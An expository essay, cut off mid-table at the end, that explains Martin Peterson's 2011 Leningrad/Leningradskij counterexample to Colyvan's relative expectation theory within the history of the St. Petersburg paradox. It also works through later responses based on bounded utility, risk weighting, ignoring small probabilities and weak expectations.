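# Martin Peterson's "A New Twist to the St. Petersburg Paradox"

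## The St. Petersburg game and the answers given up to 2008

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when the results are uncertain. It concerns a coin game which, on the standard way of valuing gambles, is worth more than any finite amount, although most people who play it win very little. Mathematicians have argued about the game since 1713. In 2011 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a three-page paper, "A New Twist to the St. Petersburg Paradox", in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In it he challenges a proposal by another philosopher, Mark Colyvan, for comparing gambles of infinite value, using an example with two further games, Leningrad and Leningradskij. Both the proposal and the example are hard to understand without knowing the original game and the answers to it.

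### The game

A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2^n units, so heads on the first flip wins 2, on the second 4, and on the third 8. How much should the player pay to play once?

The usual way to price a gamble is by its expected value: multiply each prize by its probability and add up the results. Here that gives

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

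The prizes double as fast as the probabilities halve, so every possible length of the game adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who goes by expected value should pay any finite fee to play once. But a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units and a 3/4 chance of winning at most 4. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even $25, a figure the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998) uses as its benchmark. If the prizes are in dollars, the chance of winning more than $25 is 1 in 16.

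Every prize is finite, however long the coin keeps landing tails, but the probability-weighted sum of all the prizes has no limit. Peterson stresses this in his later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, where he also concedes that "paradox" is a slightly strong word, since nobody has derived a contradiction. The problem is that a respectable rule gives advice that seems absurd.

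The puzzle dates from September 1713, when Nicolaus Bernoulli asked the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort about a game in which a player rolls a die until a six comes up. The player collects 1 coin if the six comes on the first roll, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Bernoulli wanted to know the player's expected winnings. Montmort replied that such problems were not difficult, but he did not calculate the answer. The expected winnings are infinite, because each term in the sum is 5/3 as large as the one before. Gabriel Cramér, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his treatment in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy in 1738, and the game is named after that city.

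### What money is worth to the player

Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli independently reached the same answer. They thought people should choose according to how much use they can make of the money, and that an extra coin is less useful to someone who already has a great many. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the person who gets it. On this view, the gambler should judge the game by its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

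In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of his 1738 paper, Bernoulli (1954) imagines a poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying twenty thousand ducats or nothing. The poor man would be sensible to sell it for nine thousand, and a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price, so no single price can be right for everybody. Bernoulli then assumes that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already owns. Adding up such gains makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same utility.

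Take a player who owns nothing else, and let the utility of a prize be its logarithm to base 2. A prize of 2^n ducats then has utility n, and the game has expected utility

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + ... = 2.

A sure 4 ducats also has utility 2, so the game is worth 4 ducats to this player. Bernoulli's figure is two ducats because his prizes start at 1 and each is half as large. Richer players should pay more, but not much more. Someone who owns ten ducats should pay about three, and someone who owns a thousand should pay about six.

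Cramér's letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes at length, contains two other ways of getting a finite price. Cramér first supposed that no sum above 2^24 ducats, nearly 17 million, would please him more than 2^24 ducats. With Bernoulli's smaller prizes, that makes the game worth 13 ducats. He then supposed that satisfaction grows as the square root of the money, which lowers the price to about 2.9 ducats.

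### Menger's reply

Bernoulli's answer depends on the size of the prizes. Suppose that the game pays 2^(2^n) ducats instead: 4 on the first flip, then 16, then 256, then 65,536. For Bernoulli's player, these prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + .... The mathematician Karl Menger made this point in 1934 with a similar game. The argument also works for other utility functions that have no upper limit. If utility rises without limit as money increases, then for every n there is some sum of money with utility 2^n, and a game that pays those sums has infinite expected utility. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit.

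The one sustained dissent comes from Peters (2011), who objects in *Menger 1934 revisited* that Menger calculated the value of the prizes but left out the price of the ticket. On a logarithmic scale, the loss of utility from paying for the ticket grows without limit as the price approaches the player's whole fortune, and Peters shows that this loss outweighs the infinite expected utility of the prizes. Bernoulli's player should therefore refuse to play at some finite price. This is correct, but that price is everything the player owns, and by Peters's own reckoning Bernoulli's rule recommends buying a ticket to Menger's game at any lower price. That advice is more reasonable for Menger's game than it sounds, because even the worst result returns more than six times the player's fortune, but it would be harder to accept if the prizes were smaller. The expected utility of the prizes also remains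 infinite, which is all the later puzzles require.

Decision theorists have since taken a shortcut suggested by Menger's argument and defined the prizes directly in units of utility. The player wins whatever is worth 2^n units on her own scale. For readers who doubt that money could provide that much utility, Peterson's entry gives the examples of days in Heaven and a machine that produces pleasant experiences of any strength. Pointing out that people are cautious about money no longer helps, because the utility scale already accounts for that caution.

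A more practical complaint is that nobody could offer the game. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, called anyone who did so a liar, since no bank is large enough. A casino with 2^40 dollars, about 1.1 trillion, could pay in full up to the fortieth flip, and if it paid that same maximum for any longer run, the game would be worth $41. That may well explain why people won't pay much, but it does not answer the question about the game as described. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson also point out that a player who gives the offer any chance above zero of being genuine still has an infinite expected utility, because a small fraction of infinity is still infinity.

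### A ceiling on utility

The most direct solution is still Menger's conclusion that utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome can have more than some fixed finite utility. Suppose the maximum is 1,024 (2^10) units. The first ten flips still contribute one unit each. Every longer game is worth 1,024 units, and the chance of a longer game is 1 in 1,024, so the longer games together add one more unit. The expected utility of the game is therefore 10 + 1 = 11 units.

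The arithmetic works for any ceiling, but it is harder to find a reason to believe in one, apart from the wish to be rid of the paradox. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, describes the various proposed solutions as disguised attempts to supply that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 1998 entry expresses doubt that such a reason exists, because a person who is sick of ice cream can still enjoy Mozart, and the very rich always seem to find something new to want.

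The economist Robert Aumann argued for a ceiling on utility without using the coin game. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument, if utility had no ceiling, then for any probability, however tiny, some prize would be so good that a gamble with that chance of winning it, and something dreadful otherwise, would be better than a long and happy life. Most people would not swap a good life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything. It is not obvious that they are making a mistake, though perhaps they are just bad at imagining very good prizes.

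The other support for a ceiling comes from the axioms of expected utility theory. Anyone whose preferences meet these axioms behaves as if she were maximising expected utility. One of them, continuity, applies when someone likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B. It requires that some lottery between A and C be exactly as good to her as B. Now let A be $1, B be $2 and C something of infinite value. She prefers the lottery to the $2 if it gives any chance of C, however small, and prefers the $2 if it gives none, since the lottery is then just $1. No probability of C makes the lottery exactly as good as the $2, so a person who satisfies the axiom cannot treat anything as infinitely valuable.

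That does not yet give utility an upper bound, since the prizes in the St. Petersburg game are all finite and still have no upper limit. The bound arises because the theory has to rank gambles as well as prizes. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known set of axioms, which has seven. As *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) presents his theorem, he expected a rational agent to be able to compare any two conceivable options, including ones she will never face. If there are infinitely many separate states of the world, each with some probability, and utility has no upper bound, then one of those options is a St. Petersburg game. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes Savage's bound to this combination of infinitely many states and the requirement to rank every option.

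The axioms give a reason to accept bounded utility, but only to someone who already accepts the axioms. A person who thinks that the St. Petersburg game has infinite value therefore has no reason to accept the continuity axiom, which rules infinite value out. Its defenders can answer that the axioms give numbers on a utility scale their meaning, so that "infinite utility" is meaningless without continuity. But a utility scale can be built without the classical continuity axiom. Peterson's entry mentions a 1975 theory by Heinz Skala that drops it. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaced the classical condition with a different one and recovered the main theorems without bounding utility, at least for gambles whose average is finite.

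Going without a ceiling also causes a problem. Imagine a player who has finished a St. Petersburg game and is about to learn what she won. Whatever she won is finite, so once she learns the amount, she would rather give it up and pay one unit to play a fresh game. Before she learns it, however, she should prefer the game she has already played, because the two games are identical except that the fresh one costs a unit more. Her preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, the principle is that if one option is better whichever of a list of possibilities turns out to be true, it is better already, even when the list is infinite. They attribute the problem to the fact that no possible outcome is worth exactly as much as the gamble.

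### Two games of infinite value

In 2008 Colyvan raised a problem separate from the game's price, one that arises even for someone who accepts that the game is infinitely valuable. His Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game for every outcome, so it is plainly the better game. But adding one unit to an infinite expected utility doesn't make it larger, so a person who ranks options by expected utility alone has no reason to prefer the Petrograd game.

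This problem arises only for those who reject a ceiling on utility. With a ceiling of 1,024 units, the Petrograd game is worth just under 12 units and the St. Petersburg game is worth 11.

The table shows both games and a third needed below. Each column is a state, meaning one way the world may turn out. The states here differ in when the coin first lands heads.

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 100 | ... |
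|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | ... | 2^(-100) | ... |
| St. Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... | 2^100 | ... |
| Petrograd | 3 | 5 | 9 | ... | 2^100 + 1 | ... |
| Petrogradskij | 3 | 5 | 9 | ... | 2^100 − 1 | ... |

The natural way to defend the preference for Petrograd is dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. We can see that Petrograd is better in every state without summing an infinite series, because the Petrograd player gets one unit more than the St. Petersburg player no matter when the coin stops.

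But a tiny change to a game can stop dominance from ranking it, as the Petrogradskij game shows. Petrogradskij pays one unit more than St. Petersburg in every state except one. If the first heads comes on flip 100, it pays one unit less. The chance of that is 2^(-100), which is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Almost anyone would still choose Petrogradskij, but it no longer dominates because it is worse in that one state. It also fails a looser test, stochastic dominance, which ignores states and compares only the chances of reaching each level of payoff. To pass, a game must be at least as likely as the other to reach every level, and more likely to reach some. A St. Petersburg player wins at least 2^100 units if the first heads comes on flip 100 or later, while a Petrogradskij player needs it to come on flip 101 or later, which is half as likely.

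Colyvan's answer was to change the order of the arithmetic. Expected utility theory adds up each option separately and then compares the totals, which is useless when both totals are infinite. Under his relative expectation theory, one first takes the difference between the two options in each state, weights it by the probability of that state, and adds up only then. For options A and B, where p_i is the probability of state i and u(A, i) is what A pays in that state, the value of A relative to B is

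the sum over all states i of p_i × (u(A, i) − u(B, i)).

One should choose A if the sum is positive. When both options have finite expected utilities, this rule always agrees with the ordinary method, because subtracting before adding gives the same result as subtracting afterwards. When both are infinite, subtracting first can give a finite result. Petrograd is worth one unit more than St. Petersburg in every state, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

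Petrogradskij does nearly as well. It is one unit ahead with probability 1 − 2^(-100) and one unit behind with probability 2^(-100), so the sum is 1 − 2^(-100) − 2^(-100), or 1 − 2^(-99). Peterson's entry gives 1 − (1/2)^100, which accounts for the unit not gained on flip 100 but omits the unit lost. The error is harmless because both figures are positive and almost equal to 1. The theory therefore ranks the two games, which dominance could not do, and also measures the size of the advantage.

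One could also deny that two infinitely valuable options must be equally valuable. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns expected values from the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinite numbers of different sizes and lets one multiply and divide them much like ordinary numbers. A half chance of playing the St. Petersburg game is then worth half as much as playing it for certain, whereas on the standard view both values are simply infinite. This approach again requires giving up the continuity axiom, unless probabilities can also be infinitely small.

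Much of the appeal of Colyvan's method is that it needs no new numbers. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, calls it a step in the right direction but lists cases where it gives no answer. The method requires that the probabilities of the states not depend on which option the person picks, a condition that ordinary expected utility theory can do without. The two games must also use the same coin. If St. Petersburg and Petrograd use separate coins, each state is a pair of results, one for each coin, and Petrograd is far ahead in some pairs and far behind in others. The probability-weighted gains and losses each add up to infinity, so the overall sum has no value, although Petrograd is surely as much the better game as it was before. Meacham also assumes that every outcome has a finite utility. Without that assumption, the subtraction can be undefined even within a single state.

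## Peterson's paper of 2011 and the games it turns on

Colyvan's method works as long as the payoff differences between two games have a defined sum. Peterson gives a pair of games whose differences have no such sum, although one game seems clearly better than the other. The payoffs and argument below follow his later presentation of the pair in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

### The two games

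Leningrad and Leningradskij are each a St. Petersburg game with a possible bonus. In Leningrad, if the first heads comes on the third flip, the player gets a second St. Petersburg game for free and keeps the winnings from both. Leningradskij gives the same bonus if the first heads comes on the second flip. In the table, SP stands for the bonus game.

| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
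| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
| Leningrad | 2 | 4 | 8 + SP | 16 | ... |
| Leningradskij | 2 | 4 + SP | 8 | 16 | ... |

The two games have the same ordinary prizes and differ only in the chance of winning the bonus, which is 1/4 in Leningradskij and 1/8 in Leningrad. Peterson calls it obvious that Leningradskij is worth more.

Expected utility can't explain why, because both games have infinite expected utility and would have it even without the bonus. Dominance can't explain it either, because if the first heads comes on flip 3, only the Leningrad player gets a bonus game.

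### Which paper introduced them

There is some confusion about where the example first appeared. In his encyclopedia entry, Peterson credits it to "Peterson (2013)", and his only work from that year in the bibliography is *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle* (2013). That paper addresses a different problem, based on the Pasadena game that Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. The player wins on odd-numbered flips and loses on even-numbered ones, and the expected value depends on the order in which one adds the terms. Peterson writes in the abstract that the total value of an act can depend on order in the same way even when the act's outcome is certain. He does not mention a bonus game there.

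The 2011 paper is a much better candidate. In a note to *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) discuss "Peterson's Petrogradskij and Leningradskij options", which differ only in whether the St. Petersburg bonus has probability 1/8 or 1/4. "A New Twist to the St. Petersburg Paradox" is the only work by Peterson in the references, both there and in the published version, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2015). Peterson's CV lists the 2011 and 2013 papers as separate articles, so they are not two versions of one text. The date in the encyclopedia is almost certainly a mistake for 2011.

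The original names are less certain. The game that Vallentyne and Lauwers call Petrogradskij is called Leningrad in the encyclopedia, where Petrogradskij is instead the game that pays one unit less than St. Petersburg on flip 100. Either Peterson renamed the game later or Vallentyne and Lauwers mixed up the names. Their description of the bonus matches his table, so the argument is the same under either name.

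### The undefined difference

Colyvan's rule asks for the payoff difference in each state. Take Leningradskij minus Leningrad. If the first heads comes on flip 1, both games pay 2 and the difference is 0. On flip 2, Leningradskij is ahead by a St. Petersburg game, which has infinite expected utility. On flip 3 it is behind by a St. Petersburg game. From flip 4 on, the games pay the same again. Weighting each difference by its probability gives

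1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × (+∞) + 1/8 × (−∞) + 1/16 × 0 + ...

A quarter of infinity and an eighth of infinity are both infinity, so the two probabilities, which were the only reason for preferring Leningradskij, disappear from the calculation. This leaves ∞ − ∞, which has no value in standard arithmetic. If it were 0, for instance, then ∞ + 1 − ∞ would be both 0 and 1, depending on which operation one did first, because ∞ + 1 is also ∞. Peterson subtracts in the opposite order, which swaps the signs and leads to the same result.

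Petrogradskij also had one state in which it did worse than its rival, but Colyvan's rule handled that easily because the loss was a single unit and its probability of 2^(-100) made it negligible. Here the loss is infinite, and it remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero.

Whether the theory gives a wrong answer here or no answer depends on how one states its rule. Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that in Colyvan's version, one option is at least as good as another only if the sum exists and is not negative. On that version, neither Leningradskij nor Leningrad is at least as good as the other. They prefer a weaker version, on which a sum of zero or more is enough to show that an option is at least as good, but nothing follows if the sum does not exist. The weaker version leaves the games unranked. Peterson objects that the theory cannot explain why Leningradskij is worth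 more, and this is true of both versions.

### Writing out the bonus

A defender of Colyvan might object to the table, since nobody wins an infinite amount in a St. Petersburg game and "SP" is a gamble rather than a prize. Meacham's formal statement of relative expectation theory covers only finite utilities, although he thinks decision theory should ultimately allow infinite ones too. The defender might add that a proper list of states would include the outcome of the bonus game.

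Each state can specify when the main coin first lands heads and, if there is a bonus game, when the bonus coin first lands heads. If the bonus coin first lands heads on toss m, the bonus game pays 2^m units, which is always finite.

| Main coin, first heads | Bonus coin, first heads | Probability | Leningradskij minus Leningrad | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | no bonus | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
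| Flip 2 | flip m | 1/4 × 2^(-m) | +2^m | +1/4 |
| Flip 3 | flip m | 1/8 × 2^(-m) | −2^m | −1/8 |
| Flip 4 or later | no bonus | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the main coin first lands heads on flip 2 and the bonus coin on flip 5. Leningradskij is then 32 units ahead. This state has probability 1/4 × 1/32, so it adds 1/4 to the sum. Each of the infinitely many possible lengths of the bonus game also adds 1/4, so the gains add up to infinity. The losses are −1/8 for each possible length, so they add up to minus infinity.

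Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that the total of a list of numbers is independent of the order of addition only if the positive numbers or the negative numbers have a finite sum. Here both sums are infinite, so the result depends on the order. Alternating one gain with one loss adds 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 each time, and the total grows without limit in Leningradskij's favour. Taking three losses for every gain adds 1/4 − 3/8 = −1/8 each time, which makes Leningrad infinitely better. Both orders use every term exactly once. With two losses for every gain, the total keeps returning to zero and never settles.

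Peterson's example is worse in one respect than the Pasadena game. The Pasadena game's terms shrink towards zero, so some arrangements of them give a finite total, though the total depends on the arrangement. In Peterson's example every nonzero term is either 1/4 or −1/8, and no arrangement gives a finite total.

So the trouble comes from the bonuses falling in different states, not from writing infinity as a payoff. Petrograd and St. Petersburg pay their enormous prizes in the same states, so subtraction cancels them and leaves one unit. Leningrad and Leningradskij never pay a bonus in the same state, so their bonuses don't cancel.

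A small change to the games makes this clearer. Suppose a wheel with eight equal sectors decides who gets the bonus, whatever the main coin does. Leningradskij pays the bonus on sectors 1 and 2, and Leningrad on sector 1 only, so the chances are still 1/4 and 1/8. On sector 1 both players get the same bonus game and the difference is zero. On sector 2 only the Leningradskij player gets one. There are no losses, so the sum is plus infinity and Leningradskij is the better game, at least in Meacham's slightly extended version of the theory, which allows infinite sums. If we move Leningrad's winning sector from 1 to 3, the sum is undefined again, even though neither player's chance of winning any particular amount has changed. Anyone who thinks a gamble's value depends only on the possible winnings and their probabilities should find this hard to accept.

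### Why Leningradskij seems better

The natural explanation is that Leningradskij offers the same bonus with twice the probability. To turn that into an argument, suppose first that the bonus game stops after K flips and pays nothing if heads hasn't come by then. Each flip contributes one unit of expected utility, so the bonus is worth exactly K units. It adds K/4 to Leningradskij and K/8 to Leningrad, and Leningradskij leads by

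K/4 − K/8 = K/8 units.

The lead is 1.25 units if the bonus stops after 10 flips and 125 units if it stops after 1,000. Colyvan's own rule gives these figures, because the gains and losses are finite for every stopping point K. The rule fails only when the bonus never stops.

To rank the original games, one has to assume that a ranking which holds for every K still holds without a stopping point. Hájek and Nover use a related argument to defend paying any finite price for the St. Petersburg game. The full game is at least as good as each stopped version, and the values of the stopped versions rise without limit. Dominance is enough for that argument because it concerns only one game. But removing the stopping point improves both Leningrad and Leningradskij, and dominance doesn't determine which improves more.

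The argument also assumes that both bonus games stop at the same point. If Leningradskij's bonus stops after K flips and Leningrad's after 3K, the bonuses add K/4 and 3K/8, and Leningrad leads by K/8. This is the earlier trick of counting three losses for every gain. Colyvan's rule does not require a common stopping point, though one seems fair because the bonus is the same game in both cases, and I think most people would insist on it.

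The argument also implies more than most people would want to accept. Since the lead grows without limit, a Leningrad player should give up any finite amount of utility to move her bonus from flip 3 to flip 2. Suppose she gives up a million units. She comes out ahead only if the main coin first lands heads on flip 2 and the bonus coin then lands tails at least 19 times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 2 million. Even if Leningradskij is obviously better, it is not obvious that the improvement is worth a million units, so the original paradox returns as a question about how much to give up for the exchange.

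Stochastic dominance would give a more modest reason for the preference, since it ranks games without measuring how much better one is than another. It requires Leningradskij to be at least as likely as Leningrad to reach any given level of winnings, a condition Leningradskij very nearly meets.

| Chance of winning at least | Leningrad | Leningradskij |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 8 units | 1/4 | 3/8 |
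| 10 units | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 12 units | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| 16 units | 5/32 | 5/32 |
| 18 units | 5/64 | 3/32 |

The exception is 10 units. Both games pay at least 16 if the first heads comes on flip 4 or later, which has probability 1/8. In Leningrad, the bonus comes on top of 8 units and always pays at least 2, so heads on flip 3 also guarantees 10 units. That adds 1/8, for a total of 1/4. In Leningradskij, the bonus comes on top of only 4 units, so it has to pay at least 8 to reach 10. That adds 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, for a total of 3/16.

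Leningradskij falls behind at no other level of winnings, but this failure is enough to stop stochastic dominance from ranking the games. In the wheel version, Leningradskij stochastically dominates Leningrad wherever the winning sectors are, and Colyvan's sum is still undefined when the sectors don't overlap. The wheel is therefore a stronger objection to Colyvan's theory than Peterson's own pair of games, because the preference for Leningradskij no longer depends on a limit argument.

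Treating the bonus as a single prize that is better than any finite one, without considering its possible outcomes, rescues stochastic dominance for the original pair only if 4 + SP and 8 + SP are equally good. But anyone who says they are must also say that adding one unit to a St. Petersburg game makes it no better, which is the conclusion Colyvan set out to avoid. If 8 + SP is better, stochastic dominance still fails, because only Leningrad offers a chance of that prize.

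Preferring Leningradskij therefore requires a way to trade a smaller chance of 10 units against larger chances of other amounts. A player who cared only about reaching 10 units would choose Leningrad. Risk neutrality about utility rules out that attitude because it gives every unit the same weight, whether it is added to a small prize or a large one. Risk neutrality is enough to rank the stopped games, but the original games both have infinite expected utility, so ranking them also requires the limit argument. Vallentyne and Lauwers assume risk neutrality throughout and still conclude that the original games are incomparable.

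### With a ceiling on utility

None of this is a problem for someone who agrees with Menger that utility has an upper limit. If the bonus can be worth at most 1,024 units, its expected utility is 11 units, the same as that of the St. Petersburg game with that limit. The bonus then adds 11/4 units to the value of Leningradskij and 11/8 to that of Leningrad, so Leningradskij is worth 11/8 units more. If the limit applies to the player's total winnings instead, each game is worth 1/512 of a unit less and the difference between them stays the same.

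The lead grows with the ceiling but is always finite. With a ceiling of 2^100 units, the bonus is worth 101 units and Leningradskij leads by a little under 13. These calculations require only ordinary expected utility theory, and the result no longer depends on the order of addition or on which states contain the bonus.

Peterson's example therefore has force only against people who allow unbounded utility, and it contains no argument for allowing it. This doesn't help Colyvan much, because an upper limit on utility would also remove the need for relative expectation theory in the case he designed it to solve.

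## Answers to the puzzle from 2013 to 2016

A ceiling on utility makes Peterson's bonus finite by limiting the prizes. Two proposals from 2013 and 2014 instead make it finite by limiting the influence of small probabilities. Other philosophers left the bonus infinite and changed how the games are compared.

### Giving small probabilities less weight

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that two people who agree about every utility and probability can still rationally disagree about a gamble, because one is more cautious. She represents this attitude by a function r that turns probabilities into weights. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p^2, so a 1/2 chance gets a weight of 1/4.

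The weight applies to the chance of doing at least that well. A St. Petersburg player is certain of 2 units. She has a 1/2 chance of at least 4, which is 2 better, then a 1/4 chance of at least 8, which is 4 better again, and so on. Weighting each improvement by the square of its chance gives

2 + (1/2)^2 × 2 + (1/4)^2 × 4 + (1/8)^2 × 8 + ... = 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 3.

Peterson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the rule more loosely, as squaring the probability of each prize. Read literally, that would make the game worth 1 unit, less than its smallest prize. Easwaran (2014) explains the correct version in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. It weights an outcome by how it ranks among the gamble's possible outcomes, so the worst outcomes can count for more than equally probable good ones.

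Buchak's rule easily ranks Peterson's two games. With r(p) = p^2, Leningradskij, which has the better chance of a bonus, is worth about 3.73 units, and Leningrad is worth about 3.21.

But this solution, like Bernoulli's, depends on the size of the prizes. If the St. Petersburg game pays 4^n units instead of 2^n, the sum is 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + ..., which is infinite. Two games with a bonus of that kind would also both have infinite value, so Peterson could ask his question again. Buchak accepts this point, and Peterson's entry concludes that she too must treat some probabilities as too small to matter.

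Her theory also has no effect on people who aren't cautious. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and Buchak allows that attitude. People who are cautious in her sense violate the independence axiom, which requires anyone who prefers A to B to also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same. Critics argue that an opponent can exploit anyone who violates this axiom.

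### Ignoring them altogether

The idea that some chances are too small to matter is much older. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of fifty-six does not worry about dying within the next day, although the odds against it in the mortality tables were only 10,189 to 1. But the fact that people ignore such a risk doesn't show that they are right to. A fixed threshold also leads to absurdities. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so Buffon would have to ignore every one of them, although one is certain to occur.

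Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, gives a more careful version. He holds that every lottery in every decision has a threshold probability above zero, and that the agent "need not consider" outcomes less likely than this threshold. The threshold can differ between lotteries, so it can be low enough for a pack of cards. Smith argues that no practical norm can require infinite precision. Under decision theory, people should already ignore outcomes of probability zero, and a norm that specifies an exact number should allow some tolerance around it.

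If a St. Petersburg player ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 1,000, nine outcomes remain, each contributing one unit to the expected value. If she then scales up their probabilities to add up to 1, the game is worth just over 9 units. With the same threshold, Leningradskij is worth about 10.8 units and Leningrad about 9.8.

Peterson objects that Smith's principle only permits people to ignore small chances. A player who considers every outcome breaks no rule and may still pay a fortune for the St. Petersburg game. To prevent that, Smith would have to show that rationality requires people to ignore small chances, which is harder to defend when they can consider them all.

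The permission causes a further problem for Peterson's pair, because the threshold can vary between lotteries. A player who ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 in Leningradskij but only those below 1 in a million in Leningrad values Leningradskij at about 11 units and Leningrad at about 21, and so wrongly prefers Leningrad. The principle itself does not forbid this. Smith could add a rule that lotteries under comparison share a threshold, but that rule would serve the same purpose as the common stopping point that the limit argument needed.

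Yoaav Isaacs (2016) attacks the principle more directly. According to Peterson's entry, he showed that the principle, combined with a consistency principle that Smith also accepts, leads agents to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. This is a serious problem for a proposal meant to make people more sensible about extreme gambles.

### Playing the games many times

Colyvan's method can also be changed without making the bonus finite. One change uses an idea from Easwaran (2008), whose *Strong and weak expectations* suggests that what a game pays in the long run might constrain the value of a single play. A game has weak expected value v if, for any margin around v, the average payoff is almost certain to fall within that margin after enough plays. The strong version is stricter and requires that the average almost certainly settles down to v over an endless series of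 plays. Some games have only a weak expected value, such as the Pasadena game, for which it is about 0.69 units.

The weak value is infinite if the average is almost certain to exceed any given number after enough plays. This is true of the St. Petersburg game. William Feller proved in the 1940s that, for large N, the ratio of the total winnings from N plays to N log2 N is almost certainly close to 1. The average is therefore roughly log2 N, or about 20 units after a million plays.

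Easwaran's idea alone doesn't help with Peterson's example, since both games have infinite weak values. In a 2016 paper in *Economics and Philosophy*, Vallentyne and Lauwers combined it with Colyvan's. They subtract the second game's payoff from the first's on each play. The weak value of the difference is what the average difference tends towards over many plays, and the first game is better if this value is positive.

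They call Peterson's original pair incomparable, but the definition of the combined test, together with Feller's theorem, implies a different answer. In N plays, the Leningradskij player gets about N/4 bonus games and the Leningrad player about N/8. For large N, the totals from those bonuses are close to (N/4) log2 N and (N/8) log2 N. Everything else cancels, so Leningradskij's average lead is close to

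(1/4) log2 N − (1/8) log2 N = (log2 N)/8.

This grows without limit, so Leningradskij counts as infinitely better. The order of addition no longer matters, because the coins determine which gains and losses occur and how often. The probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, which made no difference when Peterson multiplied them by infinity, now determine the result.

However, the lead grows extremely slowly. It is about 2.5 units per play after a million plays, and it would take around 2^8,000,000 plays to reach a million units per play. Yet by this test, a Leningrad player should give up a million units for a single exchange.

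Such averages may not matter to someone who will play only once. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expected value can be a very poor measure of a single play. Easwaran himself lists two objections to long-run justifications in his 2014 paper. First, a good series of choices can contain some bad ones, so the merits of the series don't necessarily apply to each choice. Second, any real series is finite, so a bad result always remains possible. Defenders of long-run justifications must still explain why a high probability of a good total is worth a small probability of a bad one, which is close to the question that expected utility was supposed to answer.

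The test also leaves some games with no weak expected value, as Bartha (2016) proved in *Making Do Without Expectations*. In his Arroyo game, result n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), and the player wins n + 1 units if n is odd and loses n + 1 units if n is even. (Peterson's entry prints the probability as 1/(n + 1), but those figures add up to more than 1.) In N plays, there is about a 63% chance that at least one play wins or loses more than N units, which moves the average by more than one unit. The average therefore never becomes reliably close to any number.

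A similar difficulty affects Colyvan's original games when they use separate coins. Petrograd's average should be one unit higher than St. Petersburg's, but rare large prizes keep pushing the two averages apart by amounts that don't shrink towards zero. The combined test therefore can't rank Petrograd and St. Petersburg, though it can rank Peterson's pair on separate coins, where one game's lead grows faster than these fluctuations.

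### Pairing the states differently

A second repair, Easwaran's 2014 theory, also handles games played with separate coins. It assumes, as most people would without noticing, that two games are equally good if they offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so it shouldn't matter whether a prize comes on heads or on tails. The theory lets one rearrange a game's prizes among equally probable states before comparing it with another game. Easwaran uses this to rank Colyvan's Petrograd game, which he calls Leningrad, above a St. Petersburg game played with a different coin.

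Leningradskij's bonus is twice as likely as Leningrad's, so Peterson's pair needs an extra coin. This coin affects nobody's winnings, but it divides flip 2 into two halves, each with probability 1/8. We can then swap Leningrad's prize on flip 3 with the 4 units in one of those halves. In the table, SP is the same bonus game for both players.

| | Flip 1 | Flip 2, extra coin heads | Flip 2, extra coin tails | Flip 3 | Flip 4 or later |
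|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Leningradskij | 2 | 4 + SP | 4 + SP | 8 | 2^n |
| Leningrad, rearranged | 2 | 8 + SP | 4 | 4 | 2^n |
| Difference | 0 | −4 | +SP | +4 | 0 |

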